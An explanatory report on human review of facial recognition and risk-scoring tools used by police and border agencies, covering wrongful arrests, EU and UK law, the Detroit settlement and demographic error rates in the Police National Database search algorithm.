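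In a hypothetical line-up of six photographs, a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is there, and picks somebody 60% of the time when he is not. An innocent suspect who looks no more like the culprit than the other five do has a 10% chance of being picked. The witness's choice of the suspect therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by six, which raises an even chance of guilt to 86%. But if the software selected the innocent suspect because he resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. The same choice would then multiply the odds by only 1.2 and raise an even chance to 55%. In both cases, the detective would see the same thing, a witness picking the suspect.

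It is good practice for the line-up to be run by somebody who does not know which photograph shows the suspect, because that person cannot give the witness hints. This does not help with the present problem, which comes from the suspect's face. It would help more to fill the other places with people who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does, since the witness would have to rely on some detail that the software had not used. The police should know that these people are innocent. That rules out the most obvious source of similar faces, the rest of the candidate list, because it might include the real culprit.

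The problem is worse if the search began with a composite image. The witness describes a face from memory, an operator turns the description into a picture, and the software finds a person who looks like the picture. If the same witness then picks that person out, the identification adds no independent evidence, because it relies on the same memory as the search. If the witness later recognizes the suspect in court, that adds nothing either, because by then the witness has also seen the photograph.

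An investigator's own comparison fails as corroboration for the same reason. Corroboration requires evidence that would probably be different if the suspect were an innocent lookalike, such as fingerprints at the scene, stolen goods in his home or his phone's location at the time. A witness can also supply it by remembering a tattoo or an accent that the camera did not record. The search for corroboration must be able to rule the suspect out. Choudhury's work meetings were evidence of this kind, but nobody seems to have checked them until he had spent hours in a cell.

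### Counting wrongful arrests

By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from facial recognition searches of the national database, according to police chiefs' documents described in Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police arrested Choudhury two months later. Big Brother Watch also mentions a roofer from Harlesden, in north-west London, whose case reached court. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026.

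Dividing these cases by the number of searches, more than 300,000 a year in Britain, would give a tiny and almost meaningless error rate, because some wrongful arrests are probably never traced to the software. Choudhury learned that software had picked him out only after he complained, about a week after his release. Someone who did not complain might blame the arrest on a witness or bad luck. Two solicitors told Wilding they were working on other claims, but most people held overnight and released without charge probably never see a lawyer about it.

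The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Choudhury had work records of his meetings, and he didn't look like the man in the footage. An innocent person who was home alone and looks like the suspect would have much more trouble proving the mistake. Police records may still list some such people as correct matches.

Wrongful arrest files also leave out successful checks. When an operator rejects every face on a candidate list, or a detective rules out a suspect by calling his employer, there is no wrongful arrest to record. The files would therefore look much the same whether reviewers caught 99% of wrong matches or only half.

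The files also do not show whether police would have made fewer mistakes without the software. The Metropolitan Police put names to 10,431 unidentified images of suspects in the year to March 2025, according to figures obtained by the former detective Mike Neville and published in New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Software made 2,126 of these identifications and people made the other 80%. Neville, who founded the force's super-recogniser unit, uses the figures to argue for spending on staff instead of technology. But the figures do not show how many identifications were correct, and people can also misidentify a face in a blurred picture. HMICFRS found that forces could not clearly show that facial recognition had improved their performance, and it could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

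Even audits that fully complied with the rule could miss many wrongful arrests. One per cent of 300,000 searches a year is 3,000 records. Suppose auditors chose them at random, followed each case to its end and found no wrongful arrests. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as three in 3,000, which would mean 300 wrongful arrests a year.

Forces would learn more by recording every match that an operator passes on, what the investigator did to corroborate it and how the case ended. They could then compare arrests that followed an independent check with arrests that did not, and count the suspects cleared by a check. HMICFRS wants national requirements for this kind of information in place by the end of 2027.

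## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Police guidance requires British investigators to corroborate a facial recognition match. Legislation and court rulings are more general. Most require a person to take part in the decision, and some specify what that person must know or be free to do. None of the rules below specifies how many of the machine's mistakes reviewers must catch.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

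The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many tools for policing, migration and border control. Article 14, on human oversight, places duties mainly on the *provider*, the company that develops a system, rather than the *deployer*, such as the police force that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

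The AI Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They found nothing in its drafting history to explain why it names only automation bias. The choice is odd for policing, because the more direct evidence from serving officers concerns confirmation bias.

Providers can meet the duty by making awareness possible, even if nobody's behaviour changes, and there is little reason to expect much change. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. In the Italian candidate-list experiment, telling people to ignore the similarity percentages did not clearly help either.

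Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider must enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises within the deployer's organisation. The provider has limited power to carry out this duty because it can improve the screen but cannot shorten the queue at passport control or stop a sergeant from questioning only the officers who disagree with the system. The Act does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

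Enforcement will also be hard. To prove automation bias, a regulator would have to show that the reviewer followed the machine when it was wrong. That requires knowing the right answer, which is often impossible with forecasts, such as a rating of who will overstay a visa. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but testing a reviewer means presenting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, which Article 14 does not require. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being prepared should refer to the latest research on automation bias and hold deployers accountable as well as providers.

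The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for policing and migration on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They also weakened a separate duty to educate staff. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to help staff learn about it, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

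### Two reviewers, with an exception for police and borders

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which covers live and retrospective facial recognition. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to passport gates that only compare a traveller with their passport photograph.

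The safest reading of "separately" is that each reviewer must compare the faces without knowing what the other decided. A second reviewer who knows the first one's answer is likely to be swayed by it, as volunteers in the Maryland experiment were, so two signatures would not necessarily meet the requirement. Both reviewers must also agree, whereas in the London trials one person in favour was usually enough for a stop.

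The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption has to come from a law, so a police force cannot exempt itself. But police and border agencies are among the main users of this technology, so the rule would cover little of its use in a country that made full use of the exception.

There are practical reasons for an exception. A person flagged by a street camera may be out of sight before a second operator can check the match, and a small border post may have only one trained officer on duty at night. Neither reason applies to most retrospective searches, where the crime happened days ago and the next step may be an arrest. A legislature could limit the exception to live use, but the AI Act does not require this.

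Even where the exception applies, other provisions of the Act forbid police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of remote biometric identification.

### Predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime when the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the ban to the principle that authorities should judge people on what they have done.

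The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity" (Mondaq, *Prohibited AI Practices*). Suppose a model rates a man as a likely burglar because of his age, debts and neighbourhood. Police are not allowed to use that rating by itself. If a witness has seen him trying door handles, they may use a tool to help them assess his involvement, and the tool then counts as high-risk.

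The word "already" matters because in many hybrid decisions the software picks someone out first and an official looks for reasons afterwards. An official who starts with a score and then finds facts to support it is also especially prone to confirmation bias.

Adding a human reviewer can therefore make a banned use permissible, which gives agencies a reason to add one for show. To prevent this, the European Commission's guidelines require any element besides the profile to be "real, substantial, and meaningful" before an agency can rely on it to avoid the ban. Under the guidelines, agencies should also document their reasoning.

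The ban does not cover forecasts about places, such as the burglary maps that police use to plan patrols, or predictions of administrative offences. Whether an offence is criminal depends mostly on national law, so a prediction that a traveller will break immigration rules might fall under the ban in one country but not in another. The EU's Court of Justice can review the classification. The AI Act does not apply to systems used purely for national security.

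Checking each case by hand has limits, as the Dutch probation service's use of OxRec shows. The service used this algorithm about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data, and the justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. If that error rate held across all uses, about 11,000 assessments a year were wrong. A probation officer reviewing one file at a time would have had little chance of noticing the pattern.

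### Decisions based "solely" on a machine

Until the high-risk duties apply, the main EU rule on automated decisions by police is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016). It bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country may allow such decisions by law, but its safeguards must include the right to have a person intervene. Article 11 also bans profiling that discriminates based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health.

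An agency could not avoid the ban on solely automated decisions by having an official click "confirm" on every result, if the ban is read like a similar rule in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. European data protection authorities' guidance on that rule requires human involvement to be more than "a token gesture".

In a related 2023 GDPR case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. If courts applied the same reasoning to policing, a risk rating that officers nearly always followed might count as the decision, even if an officer formally approved it. But frequent agreement, as with the Spanish domestic violence ratings, doesn't reliably show whether officers are using their own judgment.

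The court was more specific about air passengers' booking data, where staff already had to review each match by hand. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it said each country must also give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must apply the criteria consistently and without discrimination, and document their reviews so that others can check them. When the human and automated results differ, the authorities must prefer the human one.

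These demands are more useful to a reviewer than a reminder about automation bias, because they provide something to check a match against. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human involvement, partly because nobody might be able to tell why such a system had flagged a passenger. The court did not ask countries to measure how often reviewers are wrong, so the high rate at which reviewers reject matches remains hard to interpret.

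The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will extend manual review to a much larger group, travellers who do not need a visa. They will apply online before their trip, and software will compare their details with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If nothing matches, the system will issue the authorisation automatically. If there is a match, Frontex staff will check whether the record belongs to the applicant, and a national unit will then decide the case by hand. The unit must assess each person individually and may never refuse someone automatically because of a risk indicator. Anyone it refuses can appeal.

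Reviewers will therefore be able to correct false alarms but will not see the people the software wrongly clears. The EU plans to launch the system in the last quarter of 2026, so there is no record yet of whether staff depart from the indicators in practice.

### Britain after *Bridges*

In the leading British case, *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over its early use of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully because the law and the force's policies did not set clear enough limits on individual officers' discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court did not find the interference with Bridges's own privacy disproportionate.

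The court also considered whether human review could make up for possible bias in the software. British public bodies have an equality duty, which requires them to consider how their policies might lead to discrimination. The force had not established whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. A lower court had been reassured because officers checked each match before anyone acted on it.

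The Court of Appeal gave two reasons why this was not enough. First, the equality duty concerns the process a public body follows in making decisions, so the force had to look into possible bias for itself and could not rely on a check of individual matches instead. Second, people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify strangers, which is why judges warn juries about identification evidence. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not release the force from its duty.

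Police have since had the National Physical Laboratory test the software for bias, and the Home Office requires independent tests of any facial recognition algorithm it pays for. These tests address the court's first point but do less to address the second, because the requirement covers the algorithm and not the people who check its matches. A force could use software that treats every group equally and still stop more innocent black people if its operators were more willing to accept wrong matches of black faces.

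Later rulings have mostly concerned the rules for using the technology. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful protester whom police identified and arrested using facial recognition. The court called for detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially for live use. In 2026 Shaun Thompson, whom Metropolitan Police officers had wrongly stopped, and the director of Big Brother Watch lost a legal challenge to the force. They had argued that its policy still gave officers too much discretion. The ruling suggests that a sufficiently detailed policy can satisfy the courts without a new statute.

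The UK government wants a new legal framework. In the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, ministers described the present law as a "patchwork". To understand the rules for live facial recognition on their high street, a resident of Croydon would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and detailed local policies.

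The government committed to introducing a new legal framework with clear limits on discretion, including over when police may use the technology and who may be on a watchlist. It also proposed a single oversight body that could set standards, investigate misuse and order forces to comply. More intrusive uses would need a stronger justification and, in some cases, approval from a more senior officer or an independent body.

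These proposals deal with the first problem in *Bridges*, the choices officers make before a camera is switched on. Choices made after an alert get much less attention. None of the consultation's 17 questions asks how well an operator should be able to spot a wrong match, or whether forces should have to measure it. The proposed body could cover this through its power to make rules about how police operate the technology. But it would need reliable records, and most forces in England and Wales could not show that they had completed even the small audit they already have to do.

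### Rules for American agencies

In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' use of *high-impact* AI, meaning tools whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test these tools before use, assess and monitor their effects, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give people affected by a decision a way to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the tool, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

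Under the memorandum, a tool can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees its decisions, so an agency cannot escape the rules just by adding a reviewer, as it might try to do under a ban on solely automated decisions. The agency could still argue that the tool informs its officers but is not a principal basis for what they decide. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, could have made this argument by pointing to how often its officers rejected the tool's advice to release people, even though releases halved when that advice was removed.

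The memorandum does not bind state or city police, who work under a mix of state laws, local policies and court settlements. Washington State, for example, requires "meaningful human review" of important government decisions that involve facial recognition. The best-documented local example is Detroit, where police adopted a rule on corroboration, made another wrongful arrest and then accepted stricter rules in a settlement.

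### Detroit

Detroit police began using facial recognition in 2017. In 2018 a thief stole several watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using a still from the shop's camera returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detectives showed six photographs to a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him at home in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

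Police had already arrested another innocent man, Michael Oliver, in 2019 for snatching and throwing a phone. Oliver had tattoos on his arms, but the man in the video had none.

The Detroit police introduced their first facial recognition policy in 2019. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that officers could use the technology only for suspected violent crimes and home invasions, and could not arrest anyone based on a match alone. Officers made 136 searches in 2021.

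This policy was in force in 2023 when police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking and held her for 11 hours. A search had produced her name, and the victim then picked her photograph from a line-up. A line-up that includes the person the search produced does not corroborate the match, so officers could follow the 2019 rule with a match and an eyewitness but no independent evidence.

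Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the city settled in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that directly followed from one. Police now need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they can put that person in a line-up because of a match. The city also promised to train officers in the technology's risks and to review past cases in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

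The new rule closes the gap in the old one. It also requires much less self-knowledge than Article 14 of the AI Act. A detective can comply without noticing his own bias, because the rule forbids a particular step until he has a particular kind of evidence. A supervisor, defence lawyer or judge can check the file to see whether he had it.

Detroit police made 100 facial recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The lawsuits and the settlement probably explain much of this fall, as Biometric Update suggests, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. Searches were already below their 2021 level before the settlement took effect in mid-2024, and Woodruff's 2023 lawsuit had also brought bad publicity. The department stopped spending on facial recognition after 2022 and could instead use the Michigan State Police's system, which may have made searches less convenient.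 The number of serious crimes with a usable picture may also have changed. A comparison with a similar city that had no settlement would help separate these causes.

Even if the new rules caused the whole fall in searches, that would not show that detectives checked matches more carefully. Suppose one search in 150 led to a wrongful arrest under the old rules. If detectives were just as careless in the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025, there would still be a 78% chance of no wrongful arrests, so the absence of a new case would be weak evidence that they took more care.

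Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced an investigative lead. That proportion could easily be due to chance with so few searches, and it does not show whether the lead was correct. All nine searches concerned black men. Fewer searches reduce the chances of a wrongful arrest, but they may also leave some offenders unidentified, and the figures do not show how many. One of Detroit's police commissioners welcomed the decline because she regards the technology as a last resort, though someone who thinks it solves serious crimes could see the decline as harmful.

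A combination of a precise rule, the backing of an outside court and the risk of another expensive lawsuit probably changed behaviour in Detroit. The 2019 policy was not backed by a court, and its most important term, corroboration, could be interpreted loosely.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green's objection to rules on human oversight extends beyond the problems in Detroit. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance papers and other policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

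Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions do little, because officials already make the final decision in most of the controversial cases. Discretion does not solve the problem either, since people tend to override good advice and accept bad advice. American judges, for instance, have often overridden algorithms' recommendations to release defendants. The documents that call for meaningful oversight generally say reviewers should understand the system, be free to disagree with it and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, that most reviewers are already free to disagree, and that an algorithm can change what people pay attention to without their noticing.

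Green also thinks that the promise of human review does harm, because officials and suppliers can justify a flawed tool by pointing to the reviewer, then blame the reviewer when the tool fails. After Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief said that facial recognition had not failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation." The investigation was certainly poor, but Green points out that the chief and the suppliers had chosen to use, in a largely black city, a system known to be less accurate for black faces.

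Green would therefore move the main check from individual decisions to the decision to adopt a tool. First, the agency would have to justify the tool in writing and show evidence that its staff could oversee it. Researchers would test how people and the algorithm perform together in experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The agency would also need a plan to monitor how staff used the tool after adoption. Then the public or an elected body would have to approve the proposal. Green gives the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

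He thinks some tools, including police facial recognition, should be rejected before this process begins because no amount of accuracy would make them acceptable. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A reliable passport gate could do most of the identity checking, because whether a traveller matches a passport has a right answer. A decision to detain someone requires judgment about that person's circumstances, so officials should normally make it themselves unless rigorous research shows that an algorithm helps.

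Green's argument against individual review is strongest for forecasts and weaker where an officer can ask for a name, look at a tattoo or call an employer. He argues that people cannot be expected to supervise a system that outperforms them. But even a less accurate person can correct some of the system's mistakes if they make different ones or the person has extra information.

Institutional oversight can also become a formality. An elected council may approve a popular tool on weak evidence, and a force that neglects its audits may also neglect its monitoring plan. The experiments Green proposes would show how officers behave in a test, but officers may behave differently after two years with a system that is nearly always right. The continued monitoring he calls for may therefore matter more than the initial approval.

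### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU bodies such as Frontex handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which does not claim to interpret the law, describes twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Two concern the technology, including the belief that a system will hand control to a person in an unusual case. Seven concern how people and machines work together, including the belief that the pair will do better than either alone. The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions.

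Formal authority to override a system may have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the classification, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The offices would still have complied with a law that required only that staff have the power to override.

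Suitable intentions are harder to require by law. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme sent welfare recipients demands for money based on automated comparisons of their income records. Many employees processed the notices without proper review because managers set targets for volume. In a European experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, participants were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than a biased one's, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. If police officers behave similarly, those required to review a system's recommendations will decide according to what their force rewards.

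Some of the EDPS's examples are less convincing than others. It calls Durham police's use of a tool that predicted reoffending a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed its recommendations. That would be automation bias only if the recommendations were wrong and the officers had reason to know it. The EDPS also chose its cases to illustrate failures, so they show how oversight can go wrong but not how often it does.

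Its proposed remedies fit the experimental evidence better than general appeals for vigilance. Organisations should give reviewers enough time, show them examples of the system's failures during training and, when there is no rush, have them record their own judgment before seeing the system's. Two people can review a decision in sequence, or in parallel without knowing each other's answers, but only the second method prevents them from influencing each other. Outside auditors should examine the reviewers as well as the software. When a mistake occurs, the organisation should ask why its procedures allowed it before blaming the reviewer.

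The EDPS recommends that systems explain their output and give confidence scores, but it also warns, as Green does, that explanations can lead people to rely more on bad advice.

### What human reviewers still add

Neither Green nor the EDPS wants to leave decisions to the machine. Even poor reviewers prevent some errors, and Green cites a case in which reviewers did well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool gave child-welfare staff a risk score for each report of abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. Staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge each case without the score.

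Police reviewers who have other information can also catch some of an AI tool's errors. In the London trials, officers rejected some wrong alerts before making a stop and discovered their other mistakes by talking to the people they stopped. Acting on every alert without this review would have led to more wrongful stops.

The benefit of human review can disappear if the agency relies on it too much. Suppose a system produces ten wrong matches a week and reviewers catch half of them, leaving five. If the agency then lowers the threshold because it trusts its reviewers, and wrong matches rise to 20, ten will get through, as many as the original threshold would have produced with no review. In 2024, British police forces cited human review to argue for a lower threshold. The EDPS instead recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system, their organisation should presume that the decisions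 are automated and apply safeguards accordingly.

A human reviewer also gives the person affected someone to appeal to. An innocent man can tell an officer that he was at work, and the officer can check, whereas the software cannot consider facts outside its data. A court can later ask the officer to explain the decision. This helps little unless the officer has the authority to change the outcome. The officers who arrested Alvi Choudhury for another force may have felt they lacked that authority.

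Green objects that a right to human intervention after the event puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom will not know about the right or be able to use it. This is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone. It is also a reason to tell people when software has helped to single them out, and none of the arguments about reviewers' psychology would rule that out.

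## Ethical concerns where the state can arrest, detain or refuse entry

Banks and employers also use software to help staff make decisions about people, but someone turned down by one bank can usually try another. A person who is arrested or refused entry at a border has no such alternative. The harm also tends to come before any review. Even if a court later finds that the officer was wrong, a traveller who was sent home has already missed the wedding or job interview they were travelling to.

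Software also spreads mistakes further than one official could. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) distinguishes the "retail bias" of individual officials, which affects the people they deal with, from the "wholesale bias" of an automated system. A bad setting in a national database, for example, affects searches by every force that uses it.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the system and the organisation that chose it.

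A facial recognition operator does not choose the algorithm or the threshold, and has no say in which old custody photographs stay in the database. But the operator approves the match, so if it is wrong, the case file will contain the names of the operator and the investigator, not those of the people who made the earlier choices.

Adensamer and colleagues argue that responsibility "can never exceed the scope for decision-making". Officials cannot take responsibility for a system's results if they lack the knowledge to question them or the authority to change them. Employers often introduce a system without consulting the staff who will use it, expect faster decisions from them and still hold them responsible. When managers, developers, auditors and users are all involved, a "responsibility vacuum" may also arise, in which it is unclear who answers for a particular decision.

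On this view, an agency is responsible for the conditions in which its staff review matches, particularly their workload and the rules for disagreeing with the machine. If an operator has ten minutes to check 200 faces, or three seconds per face, the manager who set that pace shares responsibility for whatever the operator misses. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) does not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias.

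Blaming individuals can also make them less willing to disagree with a tool's recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many respondents doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour, but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

The best argument against sharing blame across a whole organisation is that someone has to be answerable. Otherwise, perhaps nobody will have to explain anything, and a detained person needs to know who can release them. Personal accountability can also improve checking. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for a different part of the task.

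This is a good reason to name the officer who decides, but others may share responsibility. An investigator can answer for failing to check an alibi, while a police chief answers for the match threshold. To judge how much blame an individual deserves, a force could give other trained reviewers the same pictures and the same amount of time. If most of them also accept the wrong match, disciplining one officer will not prevent others from making the same mistake.

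An agency can also look for gaps in responsibility before anything goes wrong. Adensamer and colleagues built Vera, a digital tool in which users record who carries out each task, who bears the consequences of failure and who has the authority to make changes, and which then flags mismatches. A British force that filled it in honestly would probably find that its operators bear the consequences of wrong matches but cannot change the threshold on the national database. The pandemic forced the researchers to shelve their planned case studies, so it is unclear how much the tool helps in practice.

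### Unequal errors in the Police National Database

The facial recognition algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database makes more mistakes about some groups than others. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers used it to search for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of women and men and of Asian, black and white people. The volunteers, whose photographs came from a 2022 Metropolitan Police dataset, were actors, extras and police cadets.

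In 3,914 of the searches, the database held no picture of the volunteer, so any face the software returned was wrong. The *false positive rate* is the share of these searches that returned at least one face scoring above the threshold. The last row of the table covers separate searches in which the volunteer was in the database.

| False positive rate at a threshold of | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
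|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Aged 12–20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 13.5% | 33.8% |
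| Aged 21–29 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 20.0% | 44.5% |
| Aged 30–41 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 15.2% | 36.9% |
| Aged 42 and over | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 15.7% |
| *Right person found, when in the database* | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

A false positive harms the lookalike whose custody photograph comes up, rather than the person in the search picture, who is not in the database. Most of the faces the software returns are from the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so a search for an unknown black woman is especially likely to bring an innocent black woman to police attention.

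At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. This ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women is so low that it may come from one volunteer's photographs. The ratio is also misleading for comparing thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces it to below five but widens the gap between the two groups from about 10 percentage points to 57.

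At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives but missed more people. It failed to find 13% of the black volunteers who were in the database, 9% of the white volunteers and 2% of the Asian volunteers. A high threshold therefore best protects innocent black people from false matches, but it makes the software less likely to identify a black suspect or missing person.

Liberty Investigates reports that the Home Office and police chiefs refused to disclose the algorithm's current threshold. But the Home Office has said that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold must be about 0.80 or lower, where the groups' false positive rates clearly differ.

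The rates in police work could be higher or lower than those in the table. The Police National Database holds about 100 times as many pictures as the test database, so the software has many more chances to find a lookalike. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, whereas police often search with poor ones. Picture quality affects the scores of both right and wrong matches.

The laboratory also notes that the mix of people in the search pictures can affect the results more than the algorithm's own bias does. It calculated what would happen if that mix matched the profile of people arrested. Black women would then make up about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top-ranked wrong faces at a threshold of 0.70. White men would make up 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the wrong faces.

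### Raising and lowering the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ministers in October, according to Liberty Investigates and Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. Biometric Update, citing the police inspectorate, reports that the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later the same month after operational feedback. (Liberty Investigates dates the reversal to the month after the increase.)

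The higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. According to POST, police ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, which is about 21,000 a month. At that rate, about 8,800 fewer searches a month would have produced a potential match. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave them little of use.

How much the forces lost depends on how many of those potential matches were correct. In the laboratory, the system found 92% of the people who were in the database even at a threshold of 0.90. Potential matches fell much more in police searches. This may be because most of the lost matches were wrong, in which case the higher threshold mainly spared officers wasted work. Equally, poor pictures may have given correct matches low scores, in which case police lost thousands of useful leads. Following up a sample of the removed matches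 would have shown which explanation was right, but nothing published suggests that anyone did this before reversing the change.

### What a human check does to unequal errors

The police forces' case for the lower threshold depended on reviewers catching the extra mistakes. Suppose police search for 1,000 black women and 1,000 white women who are not in the database, at a threshold of 0.75. The system would return a wrong face in 385 of the searches for black women and 32 of the searches for white women, assuming each false positive contains only one face. The table shows how many of these mistakes reviewers would miss under different kinds of review.

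| | Black women | White women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong faces before review | 385 | 32 | 12 |
| Reviewers accept 10% for both groups | 38.5 | 3.2 | 12 |
| Reviewers accept 2% for black women, 10% for white women | 7.7 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reviewers accept 20% for black women, 10% for white women | 77 | 3.2 | 24 |

Reviewers who catch the same share of mistakes about white women and black women prevent most of the harm but leave the ratio between the two groups' error rates unchanged. To remove the disparity, reviewers who catch 90% of the mistakes about white women would have to catch more than 99% of those about black women.

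Human review of the software's face matches could reduce the disparity in false matches between groups if the software confuses black women whom a person can easily tell apart. Review could increase the disparity if reviewers, like people generally, are worse at comparing faces from ethnic groups they seldom see, or if they accept weak matches more readily when these fit a stereotype (selective adherence).

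The laboratory did not test reviewers, so its results cannot show which of these happens. Evidence from live facial recognition is also inconclusive. A news report in the AI Incident Database notes that officers discarded four of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts, but ten alerts are too few to compare how officers treated different groups. The police inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

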